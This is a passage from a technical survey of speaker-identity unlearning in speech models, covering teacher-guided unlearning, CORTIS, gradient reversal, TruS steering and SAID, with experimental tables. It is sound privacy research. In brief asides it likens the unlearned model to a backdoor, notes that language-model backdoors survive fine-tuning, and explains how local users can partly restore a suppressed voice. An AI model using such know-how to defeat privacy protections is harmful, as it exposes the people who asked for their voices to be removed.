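To measure how well a generator copies people left out of its training data, Kim and colleagues trained Voicebox on about 50,000 hours of speech from 7,000 people and chose ten of them at random as the forget set. They had about 20 minutes of audio from each of the ten and used five minutes of it for testing. In each test, the model received three seconds of a person's speech and generated speech from a text, and a speaker-recognition network compared the output with the sample.

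The original model's speech had an average similarity of 0.708 to the ten speakers. A model trained from scratch without their recordings scored 0.687, and the original model scored 0.675 after further training on everyone else's recordings. On the same scale, two real recordings of one person have an average similarity of 0.66, and recordings of two different people 0.09. The model trained from scratch therefore copies the ten speakers about as closely as two real recordings of one person match, although it was not trained on their recordings.

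The result also holds for a second generator, F5-TTS. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, continued training it without ten of its speakers, and the similarity of its output to their voices fell from 0.657 to 0.656.

### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Kim and colleagues use the generator's ability to speak without a voice sample to supply the missing correct answer. Their method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, starts with two copies of the original model. The teacher $\theta$ stays fixed, and the student $\theta^-$ will become the new model.

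For a protected speaker's recording $x^f$ with text $y$, the teacher reads out $y$ with no sample. The result, $\bar{x} = \theta(y)$, has the right words and timing but a random voice. The student hears the unmasked parts of $x^f$, as in ordinary training, but has to produce $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big( (\bar{x} - x_0) - v_{\theta^-}(w^f, t, y, x^f_{\text{ctx}}) \big) \big\|^2, \qquad w^f = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\bar{x}$$

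For recordings $x^r$ of other speakers, the student trains on the original task:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big( (x^r - x_0) - v_{\theta^-}(w^r, t, y, x^r_{\text{ctx}}) \big) \big\|^2, \qquad w^r = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x^r$$

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{remain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The weight of 0.2 applies to the retained speakers, so the forget loss has a weight of 0.8. Only about a fifth of the training samples come from protected speakers. If the software averages both losses over the whole batch, the larger weight offsets the smaller number of samples, and both groups have about the same influence.

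The teacher's voice changes every time, so the student can't lower the loss by always using the same substitute. For protected speakers, it has to learn the whole range of voices that the teacher produces without a sample. This meets the requirement that the substitute not be a fixed distortion. The loss also can't fall below zero, so training avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent.

The finished model resembles one with a backdoor, where the protected voice is the trigger and the planted behaviour is to ignore the sample. To treat that voice differently, the model must still be able to recognise it, so it probably retains some information about how the speaker sounds even though it no longer copies them.

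### Other losses on the same ten speakers

Sample-Guided Unlearning, from the same paper, takes less computation and doesn't need a teacher. It joins a protected speaker's recording to a retained speaker's, hides all of the second one, and trains the model to reconstruct it. The model learns that a different voice can follow the protected one. The hidden part always lies at the edge of the joined recording, because hiding a stretch in the middle would force the model to blend two people with different tempo and rhythm. The drawback is that the model only has audio on one side of the gap during training.

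Kim and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the protected speakers' recordings and a related method that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL method makes the new model's output differ as much as possible from the original model's on protected speakers and as little as possible on everyone else. In the table, "others" are people from a separate test set whose speech was not used to train any of the models.

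| Model | Similarity, protected | Similarity, others | Word error rate, protected | Word error rate, others | spk-ZRF, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.846 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 0.842 |
| KL method | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% | 0.810 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.866 |
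| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.871 |

The KL method's similarity was low (0.179) because the model had learned to answer protected speakers with something close to noise, which doesn't resemble the speaker to a speaker-recognition network. The word error rate reveals this failure. Gradient ascent damaged the model's copying of all speakers. Both methods only push the model away from its old output. Kim and colleagues add that voice and words are entangled in the network, so pushing the model away from the voice also damages the words.

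Teacher guidance lowered similarity to the protected speakers to 0.169, within the normal range for two different people, and lowered it by only 0.018 for other speakers. Twenty-five listeners also rated the likeness between sample and output on a scale from 1 to 5. For protected speakers, the rating fell from 4.44 with the original model to 1.28 with the new one. For other speakers, it rose from 4.47 to 4.67. Unprompted speech became slightly less natural and varied.

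Voicebox originally took 500,000 steps to train, and the unlearning method took 145,000. Most of the forgetting happened in the first tenth of the unlearning steps. The model also became worse at copying other people during that period, and most of the remaining training went into restoring that ability. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator trained on the LibriTTS corpus and stopped after 10,000 steps, similarity to the protected speakers fell from 0.503 to 0.184, but similarity to other speakers also fell, from 0.610 to 0.548.

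Erasure could also affect people who merely sound like a protected speaker. To test this, Kim and colleagues selected samples from retained speakers whose similarity to some protected recording exceeded 0.40. Teacher guidance lowered the copying of these voices from 0.637 to 0.622, while the sample-guided variant lowered it to 0.411. The small drop under teacher guidance is encouraging, but the 0.40 threshold is well below 0.57, the similarity that three quarters of same-speaker pairs exceed. The test therefore provides little evidence about how erasure would affect siblings or skilled imitators.

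The strength of the effect also depends on a setting that the user controls. Like many generators, Voicebox exaggerates the influence of its inputs when it speaks, by following

$$\hat{v} = (1+\alpha)\, v_\theta(w, t, y, x_{\text{ctx}}) - \alpha\, v_\theta(w, t)$$

where the last term ignores both text and voice sample. The main results use $\alpha = 0.7$. With $\alpha = 0$, similarity to protected speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.265. That is still far from a copy, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can get a little closer to the voice without any retraining.

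### The spk-ZRF randomness score

Low similarity doesn't show that the substitute voice is random. A model that always answered with the same stranger's voice would have low similarity too. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a score called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting, or spk-ZRF. For each test text $y_i$, the new model reads the text with a speaker's sample, and the original model reads it without one. A speaker-recognition network turns the two outputs into embeddings $s_i$ and $\bar{s}_i$, and the softmax function turns these into lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, $P_i$ and $Q_i$. The score is

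$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q_i)$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two lists are identical. A score near 1 should mean the voices are about as random as those the original model produces without a sample.

In practice the score barely changes. The original model, which copies protected speakers faithfully, already scores 0.846, and the best result is 0.871. The original model's scores for protected and other speakers differ by 0.011, almost half of that gain. Lee and colleagues measured 0.925 on F5-TTS before any unlearning, so a score means little without the same generator's starting score.

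A deeper problem is that the definition compares single pairs of voices. Two random voices usually differ, so perfect randomness would also score below 1. A model that always answered in one average-sounding voice might even score higher than a truly random one, although the score is meant to measure randomness. This is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves much like a squared distance, and the centre of a cloud of points is, on average, half as far from the points in squared distance as two random points are from each other. Kim and colleagues' plots of the embeddings are better evidence of randomness, since the outputs for different protected speakers mix together instead of forming a cluster for each.

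### Speakers who were never in the training data

Most people who ask for protection will not be in the model's training data. Kim and colleagues tested this case with one LibriTTS speaker whose voice was not used to train their Voicebox model. Teacher guidance cut similarity to that speaker from 0.678 to 0.186, while similarity for other people fell from 0.649 to 0.630. With the sample-guided variant, the scores were 0.157 and 0.602. Despite these results, Lee and colleagues later wrote that the two methods "cannot handle unseen individuals".

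The loss does not require the speaker to have been in the original training data. The developer does need recordings of the person and has to run the training again, which may be the practical obstacle Lee and colleagues had in mind. Their method, TruS, skips the training and alters the model's activations while it generates speech. One test speaker is weak evidence, and LibriTTS consists of audiobook readings, like the model's training data. A voice from a phone call or a noisy video would be a harder test.

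### The same idea on StyleTTS2

Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted teacher guidance to StyleTTS2. In this speech generator, a style encoder turns a voice sample into a vector, a diffusion module learns to generate such vectors, and a decoder uses them to produce speech. The researchers trained only the diffusion module to preserve the model's other abilities.

The replacement voice belongs to a real retained speaker. In half of the training examples, a protected speaker's sample replaces the retained speaker's sample, but the target stays the same. The loss is the squared distance between the diffusion module's output $z$ and the target vector $z_{\text{target}}$. A frozen copy of the original module computes the target in the teacher-guided version, and the style encoder produces it directly in the encoder-guided version.

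A third version adds a triplet loss to encoder guidance whenever the sample comes from a protected speaker:

$$\max\big(0,\; \|z - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 - \|z - z_{\text{neg}}\|_2^2 + 0.3 \big)$$

Here $z_{\text{neg}}$ is a vector from a protected speaker. The term is zero once the output is closer to the target than to the protected voice by a margin of 0.3, so it has a stopping point, unlike plain gradient ascent.

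Lertpetchpun and colleagues measured similarity with a different speaker-recognition network from the one in the Voicebox experiments. Two unrelated voices score about 0.63 on its scale, so the similarity values are much higher than in those experiments. They also report how well similarity separates retained from protected speakers, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the output for a randomly chosen retained speaker is closer to that speaker's sample than the output for a randomly chosen protected speaker is to theirs. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation.

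The table compares the methods with a perfect filter, which identifies samples from protected speakers and replaces them with someone else's before they reach the unmodified model. Each cell gives the results for 1, 15 and 100 protected speakers, all from the training data.

| Method | Similarity, protected speakers | AUC | Word error rate, protected speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.47 / 0.51 / 0.49 | 2.7% / 2.8% / 2.8% |
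| Perfect filter | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 2.6% / 2.6% / 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.77 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 2.6% / 2.7% / 2.8% |
| Encoder-guided | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.57 | 3.0% / 2.9% / 2.9% |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.48 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.76 / 0.64 | 7.9% / 3.9% / 5.3% |

Teacher guidance changed the voice much less on StyleTTS2 than on Voicebox. By a rough measure, it moved the voice about 44% of the way from a full copy to a stranger's voice for a single speaker on StyleTTS2, compared with about 87% for ten speakers at once on Voicebox. The set-ups differ in several ways, including which parts of the model could change, so it's unclear which difference matters most. Encoder guidance separated the two groups better than teacher guidance at every size. Lertpetchpun and colleagues think the teacher's output adds needless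 noise to the target.

For one speaker, the triplet loss gives a similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.63 for the perfect filter. A human stranger's voice also scores 0.63, so anything much lower is unlikely to be a normal voice. The speech also got worse, with its word error rate rising to 7.9% and an automatic rating of naturalness falling from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the loss pushes the style vector outside the range of natural voices, to values the decoder has never handled. If so, part of the apparent gain in privacy comes from damage to the speech.

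With 100 protected speakers, all the trained versions largely failed. The best one reached an AUC of 0.64 and also copied retained speakers less well, with similarity down from 0.87 to 0.78. When so many speakers are protected, pushing a voice away from one can push it towards another. The perfect filter still reached an AUC of 0.91, so the difficulty is in teaching the network to distinguish 100 people from everyone else.

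Lertpetchpun and colleagues also found that speakers known from the training data are harder to suppress than strangers. The best AUC was 0.95 for one known speaker and 0.99 for one stranger. For groups of 15, it was 0.77 for known speakers and 0.81 for strangers. These results come partly from the triplet loss, which garbled the 15 strangers' speech, giving a word error rate of 18.2%. However, known speakers were harder to suppress in every trained version. With teacher guidance, for example, the AUC was 0.66 for 15 known speakers and 0.76 for 15 strangers.

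This makes sense if the model represents most precisely the voices it trained on. But the comparison involves different people in each group, and only one person in the single-speaker case. The Voicebox results don't show this pattern, with final similarities of 0.169 for known speakers and 0.186 for the stranger.

### Worst-case similarity and crowded voices

The output for one protected speaker might resemble another protected speaker. To check for this, Lertpetchpun and colleagues compare each output $u$, made from a sample of speaker $s_i$, with the average embedding $\bar{e}_s$ of every other speaker in the forget set $\mathcal{F}$, and keep the highest value:

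$$\text{Max-FSSIM} = \mathbb{E}_u \Big[ \max_{s \in \mathcal{F}\setminus\{s_i\}} \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(u), \bar{e}_s\big) \Big]$$

where $\phi(u)$ is the embedding of the output. (Avg-FSSIM, a milder version, takes the average over the other speakers instead of the maximum.) The worst-case value stayed at 0.91 for 15 known speakers under every method. For 100 speakers it was between 0.91 and 0.95. Since the recognition network's standard threshold for "same person" is 0.86, Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that worst-case identity leakage remains unsolved.

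The untouched model and the perfect filter both score 0.91 for 15 speakers and 0.94 for 100, although the filter gives the generator only samples from retained speakers, so it has no protected voice to copy. The filter's score is just as high because, among 15 or 100 people, at least one usually sounds close to any given voice, at least to this network. Adding more people to the forget set raises the maximum further. The measure may therefore reflect how close together the voices are as well as any leakage.

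A second baseline, an automatic filter that replaced any sample whose similarity to a protected recording exceeded 0.86, supports this. Even with a single protected speaker, the filter lowered the retained speakers' similarity from 0.87 to 0.63, the value for unrelated voices, so it must have replaced nearly everyone. At that threshold, the network's similarity scores evidently don't distinguish one protected person from the rest of the corpus. Measuring Max-FSSIM on real recordings of unrelated people would give a useful reference value, and listeners could judge whether a pair at 0.91 sounds alike.

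### Teacher guidance on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues applied the released code for both guided methods to F5-TTS, which, like Voicebox, turns noise into speech by flow matching. They chose ten speakers from its training data to protect. Teacher guidance took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered similarity to these speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510. Similarity fell almost as much for other people, from 0.678 to 0.549, so the training had mostly weakened voice copying in general. The sample-guided variant took 48 hours and lowered similarity to 0.106 for the protected speakers, but also to 0.290 for other people.

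Lee and colleagues ran these methods for comparison with their own, and a method usually does best when run by people who have tuned it. F5-TTS may also be a poorer teacher if it generates worse speech without a voice sample. Still, the failure is large, and F5-TTS is close in design to Voicebox, the only model on which teacher guidance has produced strong results so far.

### Requests that arrive one after another

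In all these experiments, the developer knows every protected speaker at the start, but real requests would arrive over months or years. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed speakers from Voicebox one at a time, without using the recordings from earlier requests.

Teacher guidance reduced similarity to the first speaker from 0.721 to 0.164, but it rose back to 0.612 after the second request. After the third, similarity to the second speaker had returned to 0.546. Both voices came back without the speakers' own recordings, which a deliberate attempt to restore a voice would use.

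The retain loss causes the model to regain its ability to copy the first speaker. It trains the model to copy whatever voice it hears, and once the first speaker's recordings are gone, no term in the loss makes an exception for that speaker. Many language-model backdoors, by contrast, survive ordinary fine-tuning. One difference is that clean text rarely trains a model to change its response to a rare trigger, while each retained voice trains the speech generator to copy voices in general.

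The developer could keep all the recordings and repeat the training for the full list each time. That took 87.5 hours for three speakers. It also requires storing the voices of the people who asked the developer to delete their data, which Kim, Kang and colleagues call the data retention paradox.

Their method, CORTIS, adds two restrictions to teacher guidance. The first limits which weights may change. For each weight, the method computes the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of a loss and estimates how much that loss depends on the weight. Let $F_{f_i}$ be the value for the forget loss on the current speaker, $F_{f_1}, \dots, F_{f_{i-1}}$ the values saved from earlier speakers, and $F_{\mathcal{R}}$ the value for the retained speakers. Each weight then gets the score

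$$\frac{F_{f_i} + \epsilon}{\max\big(F_{\mathcal{R}}, F_{f_1}, \dots, F_{f_{i-1}}\big) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only the 30% of weights with the highest scores can change. The ratio resembles the one in Selective Synaptic Dampening, except that it also protects weights that mattered for earlier erasures.

The second restriction limits the direction of change. While the model forgets a speaker, the method saves snapshots of the gradient and condenses them into at most 40 main directions. Later training may not move the weights along these directions. If the columns of $U$ are the saved directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, every weight update $\delta$ becomes

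$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - U U^{\top} \delta$$

If a model had two weights and the only saved direction were (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). This would remove the part of the update that could undo the earlier erasure and keep the rest.

The table shows the model after three requests. Kim, Kang and colleagues borrowed two ways of limiting change, update penalty and selective fine-tuning, from work on image generators and combined them with teacher guidance.

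| Method | First speaker | Second speaker | Third speaker | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| Sample-guided | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.315 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| Teacher-guided, update penalty | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.106 | 0.580 |
| Teacher-guided, selective fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.110 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS without the limit on direction | 0.334 | 0.397 | 0.120 | 0.546 |
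| CORTIS | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.557 |

To judge these values, Kim, Kang and colleagues compared 200 pairs of real recordings. Leaving out extreme cases, pairs from different people scored at most 0.32 and pairs from the same person at least 0.46. By this standard, only CORTIS kept all three speakers forgotten and still copied everyone else's voice. Making changes smaller or limiting them to fewer weights did not bring the earlier speakers' scores below 0.32. Sample guidance did keep them forgotten, but the model lost its ability to copy anyone.

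After five requests, similarity to each of the five speakers was below 0.18, and a later request took 3.5 hours instead of 29. But similarity for other people had dropped from 0.649 to 0.527. Removing ten speakers at once with plain teacher guidance had left it at 0.631, so handling requests in sequence makes the model worse at copying other people. The size of the drop followed no clear trend as the number of saved directions changed. With 20, 30 and 40 directions, similarity for other people after three requests was 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557, and the lowest of these is close to the 0.46 line. The five speakers sounded very different from one another, with similarities of at most 0.233, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new request comes from someone who sounds like an earlier one.

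CORTIS discards the recordings but keeps each earlier speaker's Fisher values and gradient directions, which it needs for every later request. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method, which merges separately trained models, partly because it stores a model for each speaker from which one can recover a direction specific to that person. The gradients CORTIS saves are also specific to one person's voice, so the same objection could apply to them under a strict reading of the right to erasure.

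## Removing speaker identity from internal representations

Teacher guidance and its variants train a speech generator to treat each protected voice as an exception, which takes hours and can undo earlier exceptions. Other methods change the model's hidden activations, which contain information about the speaker. Most of them train the network so that its activations reveal less about who is speaking, but one edits the activations while the model runs.

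### Training against a speaker classifier

The oldest approach trains a network against a classifier that learns to identify the speaker. Its main tool, the gradient reversal layer, comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which used it to make a network's features independent of the data's source.

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, applied it to a speech recogniser split into two parts. An encoder runs on the user's device and sends its activations to a server, where a decoder turns them into text. Anyone with access to the server could use those activations to work out who is speaking. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attached a speaker classifier to the encoder's output and trained all three parts on

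$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_d}\;\max_{\theta_s}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta_e,\theta_d) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}(\theta_e,\theta_s)$$

Here $\theta_e$, $\theta_d$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of the encoder, the decoder and the speaker classifier. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the transcription loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}$ and the encoder's weights to increase it while keeping the transcription accurate. The coefficient $\alpha$ balances the encoder's two goals.

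The gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. It passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a single pass trains both sides. With a step size of $\eta$, the updates are

$$\theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}}{\partial \theta_s}, \qquad \theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\partial \theta_e} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}}{\partial \theta_e}\right)$$

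For the encoder, this is gradient ascent on the speaker loss, but the classifier limits how high the loss can go. A classifier can always ignore its input and give each of $K$ speakers a probability of $1/K$, for a loss of $\log K$, so the encoder can't push the loss above that as long as the classifier keeps adapting to the encoder. The experiment had 251 speakers, so the limit was $\log 251 \approx 5.5$, reached when the classifier can do no better than guess.

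Srivastava and colleagues measured privacy by how often the classifier named the right person among the 251 known speakers. They also trained a separate speaker-verification system on the activations and measured its equal error rate on 29 people who were new to all the models. A higher equal error rate means better protection, and 50% is chance.

| Representation | Word error rate | Known speakers identified | Equal error rate, new speakers |
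|---|---|---|---|
| Sound features before the encoder | – | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| Encoder, no opponent ($\alpha = 0$) | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Encoder, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Encoder, $\alpha = 2$ | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Learning to transcribe already removed much of the speaker information. Adversarial training then seemed to remove nearly all the rest for known speakers, but it made new speakers easier to verify than before. Since a service's users would mostly be new speakers, the training gave them less protection. It also made the recogniser slightly worse at transcription.

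Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been too weak, the 251 speakers too few or the value of $\alpha$ wrong, and that the classifier was never trained for verification. The two tests also used different attackers. The test on known speakers used the classifier from the adversarial training, trained for five more epochs, whereas the verification system was trained from scratch on about 374,000 recordings. The 2.5% may therefore understate how well a new attacker could identify the known speakers.

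Later work supports this suspicion. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026), which studies models that predict a listener's short responses such as "mm-hm", reports that the classifier's accuracy can fall to chance under gradient reversal even when identity can still be recovered from the activations. Its remedy is to freeze the activations after training and test them for identity information with a new classifier. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) also describes adversarial removal as often incomplete.

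*SISER* (2026), on recognising emotion in speech, attributes part of the problem to the objective, which rewards the encoder for any kind of classifier failure. For example, the encoder could make Anna's activations look like Ben's and Ben's like Anna's. The classifier would then be wrong about both, but swapping the two names would identify them perfectly. This resembles trigger shifting, where a repaired network swaps one wrong class for another. *SISER* instead trains the encoder to make the classifier's output uniform over all speakers, and uses a stronger classifier to detect more of the speaker information.

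### Hiding identity in health screening

Gradient reversal has a second use in medical research, where data often come from few people and a model can learn to recognise the patients instead of their condition. Reyner-Fuentes, Rituerto-González and Peláez-Moreno (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Speaker-Agnostic Detection of Gender-Based Violence Condition in Speech*, tried to detect from speech whether a woman had survived gender-based violence. They used one-second clips from recordings of 39 survivors with mild remaining trauma symptoms and 39 other women of similar ages.

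Each training round had three steps. The first trained the speaker classifier with the encoder frozen, and the other two trained the encoder and the condition classifier with the speaker classifier frozen. The loss weighted confusing the speaker classifier at 0.8 and detecting the condition at 0.2.

Reyner-Fuentes and colleagues then trained a new speaker classifier on the frozen activations, and it identified the right woman in 66.72% of the one-second pieces. A network trained directly to identify the speakers reached 91.34%, and random guessing would give about 1.3%. Identity was harder to recover but still largely present, and an attacker with a longer recording could combine guesses from many one-second pieces.

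Accuracy in detecting the condition, tested on women left out of training, rose from 60.26% to 64.10%. Reyner-Fuentes and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that speaker traits had been causing the model to make errors. But with 78 women, the increase is from 47 correct answers to 50, which could easily be chance.

The study design also limits how much speaker identity can be removed. Each woman stays in one group throughout, so activations with no information about who is speaking would have none about the condition either. This limit doesn't explain the high figure, because someone who knew only a woman's group could identify her by guessing 2.6% of the time (one in 39). *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) applies gradient reversal to flare-ups of lung disease, which can come and go in the same person.

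### Steering a generator away from one voice

Adversarial training tries to hide every speaker's identity, whereas TruS, which Lee and colleagues built on F5-TTS, suppresses only the voices of people who ask for it. It needs one recording of each person and no training. TruS assumes that a voice corresponds to a direction in the generator's activations, which it can weaken without changing the words.

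The developer first runs the generator with voice samples from 30 other people. For each layer $\ell$ and each step $t$ of the generation, the developer averages the 30 outputs of the feed-forward part of the layer. The result, $P^{(\ell,t)}$, stands for a typical voice. When a protected speaker's sample arrives, it produces activations $X^{(\ell,t)}$, and the direction from the typical voice to this one is

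$$S^{(\ell,t)} = \frac{X^{(\ell,t)} - P^{(\ell,t)}}{\big\|X^{(\ell,t)} - P^{(\ell,t)}\big\|_2}$$

TruS then subtracts a multiple of the part of $X$ that lies along $S$ (leaving out the indices):

$$\bar{X} = X - \alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S, \qquad \alpha = 1.2$$

Since $S$ has length 1, the component that remains is

$$\bar{X}\cdot S = (1-\alpha)(X\cdot S) = -0.2\,(X\cdot S)$$

A strength of 1 would remove the component exactly. At 1.2, the edit reverses the component and shrinks it to a fifth of its original size, so a component of 5 becomes −1.

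This does not necessarily move the activation past the typical voice, because the formula measures the component from zero rather than from $P$. Suppose $X$ and $P$ have the same length and are a distance $d$ apart. The component of $X$ along $S$ is then $d/2$, and the edit moves $X$ by $1.2 \times d/2 = 0.6d$ towards $P$. It stops $0.4d$ short of $P$, so much of what distinguished the voice at that point may survive.

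TruS edits only the layers and steps where the voice stands out. It computes the cosine similarity between $X$ and $P$ at every layer and step, averages it over the steps of each layer, and finds the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these layer averages. It selects the layers whose average is below $\mu + \sigma$, and within each of them edits only the steps with below-average similarity.

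Lee and colleagues tested ten speakers from the generator's training data and ten from another collection.

| Protected speakers | Similarity, before | Similarity, after | Word error rate, before | Word error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Not seen in training | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

The method works about equally well on unseen speakers, but their word error rate rose by 1.23 points, so the edit also disturbed the words somewhat. At a similarity of 0.477, the output is still far from sounding like a different speaker. That score is close to the 0.510 that teacher guidance reached on seen speakers and far above the 0.106 of the sample-guided variant, though that variant also ruined the copying of everyone else's voices.

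Lee and colleagues used acted emotional speech to test whether the method preserves emotion. Emotional similarity between the sample and the output fell only from 0.732 to 0.723, while speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131. But the unedited generator hardly copied these speakers, so the test doesn't show what happens to emotion when the method has to suppress a good copy of a voice.

The method selects which layers to edit, but editing all of them gave nearly the same similarity, at 0.462 for seen speakers and 0.491 for unseen ones. Selection lowered the word error rate for seen speakers from 3.71% to 3.25% but raised it for unseen ones from 3.12% to 3.26%. The number of people in the average had an irregular effect on similarity for seen speakers, which was 0.535 with 10 people, 0.477 with 30 and 0.525 with 50. Nothing in the method explains why 30 should work better than 10 or 50,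 so differences of about 0.05 may be noise.

TruS doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the problem with teacher guidance, where a new request could undo an earlier one. It also doesn't affect the copying of other voices, provided that the system edits the activations only for protected speakers. This requires the system to keep voice embeddings of everyone who has opted out and recognise their samples. The experiments apply the edit to the right people and do not measure recognition mistakes. The automatic filter for StyleTTS2 replaced nearly everyone's sample, which suggests that such mistakes could be common.

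The main limit of TruS is that anyone who has the weights can run the generator without the edit, an objection Lertpetchpun and colleagues also raise against filters. TruS therefore suits a company that offers speech generation through its own servers, but it gives no protection once the weights are public.

### Forgetting a speaker but still transcribing their speech

The aim for speech recognisers is to remove traces of a speaker's identity from the activations while still transcribing that person's speech. Ok and colleagues adapted HuBERT, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, to transcribe recordings of 100 people, then tried to unlearn five of them. They also trained a reference model on only the other 95.

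To find which layers hold traces of the speakers, the researchers trained an attacker to tell from one layer's activations whether a speaker had been in the training data. For the five speakers, they tested it on recordings that neither model had been trained on, so success couldn't come from memorizing particular files. In the early layers, the attacker's accuracy was above 0.8 for both models. The reference model was not trained on any recordings of these speakers, so its early layers must separate voices by their sound, even when the speakers are new to the model.

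The results for the two models diverged at layer 6, where the attack's accuracy was 0.75 on the original model and 0.52, close to chance, on the retrained one. The difference persisted through several later layers and shrank towards the end of the network, where the activations mostly encode the words. Without the retrained model for comparison, Ok and colleagues could have mistaken the early layers for the source of the leak, because the attack succeeds best there.

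Their method, SAID (Speaker-Aware Identity Dispersion), attaches a small speaker classifier to layer 6 and trains it with the rest of the network frozen. This produces a speaker embedding $\Psi_\theta(x)$ for each recording $x$. Clustering the embeddings of the forgotten speakers gives a centre $c_s$ for each speaker $s$. The encoder then trains to move the recordings away from their centres:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAID}} = \log\!\left(1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(\Psi_\theta(x), c_s) - m}{\tau}\right)\right), \qquad m = 0$$

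The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss falls. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss would be about 5 at a cosine of 0.5, about 0.7 at 0 and less than 0.01 at −0.5. Training therefore has little effect on a recording once its embedding is somewhat more than 90° from its old centre. Two further terms preserve transcription and the embeddings of the retained speakers. The transcription loss uses only the retained speakers' recordings, assuming that the model will handle forgotten speakers like any unfamiliar speaker.

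Ok and colleagues applied the competing methods to the same speaker embedding. Bad Teaching trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set. SCRUB pushes the model's output away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps it close on the retain set. DUCK also uses distances to cluster centres. The membership columns give the attacker's score, and the best value in each is the closest to the retrained model's.

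| Method | Word error rate, forgotten | Word error rate, new speakers | Word error rate, retained | Membership, forgotten | Membership, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.69% | 7.75% | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Retrained | 11.05% | 7.06% | 7.43% | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.58% | 6.36% | 6.64% | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61% | 6.57% | 6.91% | 64.4 | 78.0 |
| Random labels | 7.60% | 6.64% | 6.91% | 47.6 | 75.1 |
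| Bad Teaching | 7.86% | 6.47% | 6.98% | 53.4 | 74.2 |
| SCRUB | 99.56% | 6.33% | 6.79% | 43.0 | 77.6 |
| DUCK | 8.90% | 6.96% | 7.07% | 58.9 | 74.9 |
| SAID | 9.55% | 7.30% | 7.60% | 52.6 | 74.8 |

After gradient ascent, the recogniser got almost every word from the five forgotten speakers wrong, although it transcribed everyone else well. The attacker also recognised those five more easily than before (64.4 against 60.1). If a model fails only on a few particular people, an attacker can tell that something about them is special.

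SAID scores 52.6 on membership, almost the same as the retrained model's 52.7, but Bad Teaching is close at 53.4. The test used a tenth of the recordings of five people, so the 0.8-point difference between the two methods means little. Bad Teaching also transcribed the forgotten speakers better, with a word error rate of 7.86% compared with SAID's 9.55%. Ok and colleagues count SAID's higher rate in its favour because the retrained model's is higher still. That is right if the goal is to remove the data's influence, but a person who asks for privacy would presumably prefer the lower error rate.

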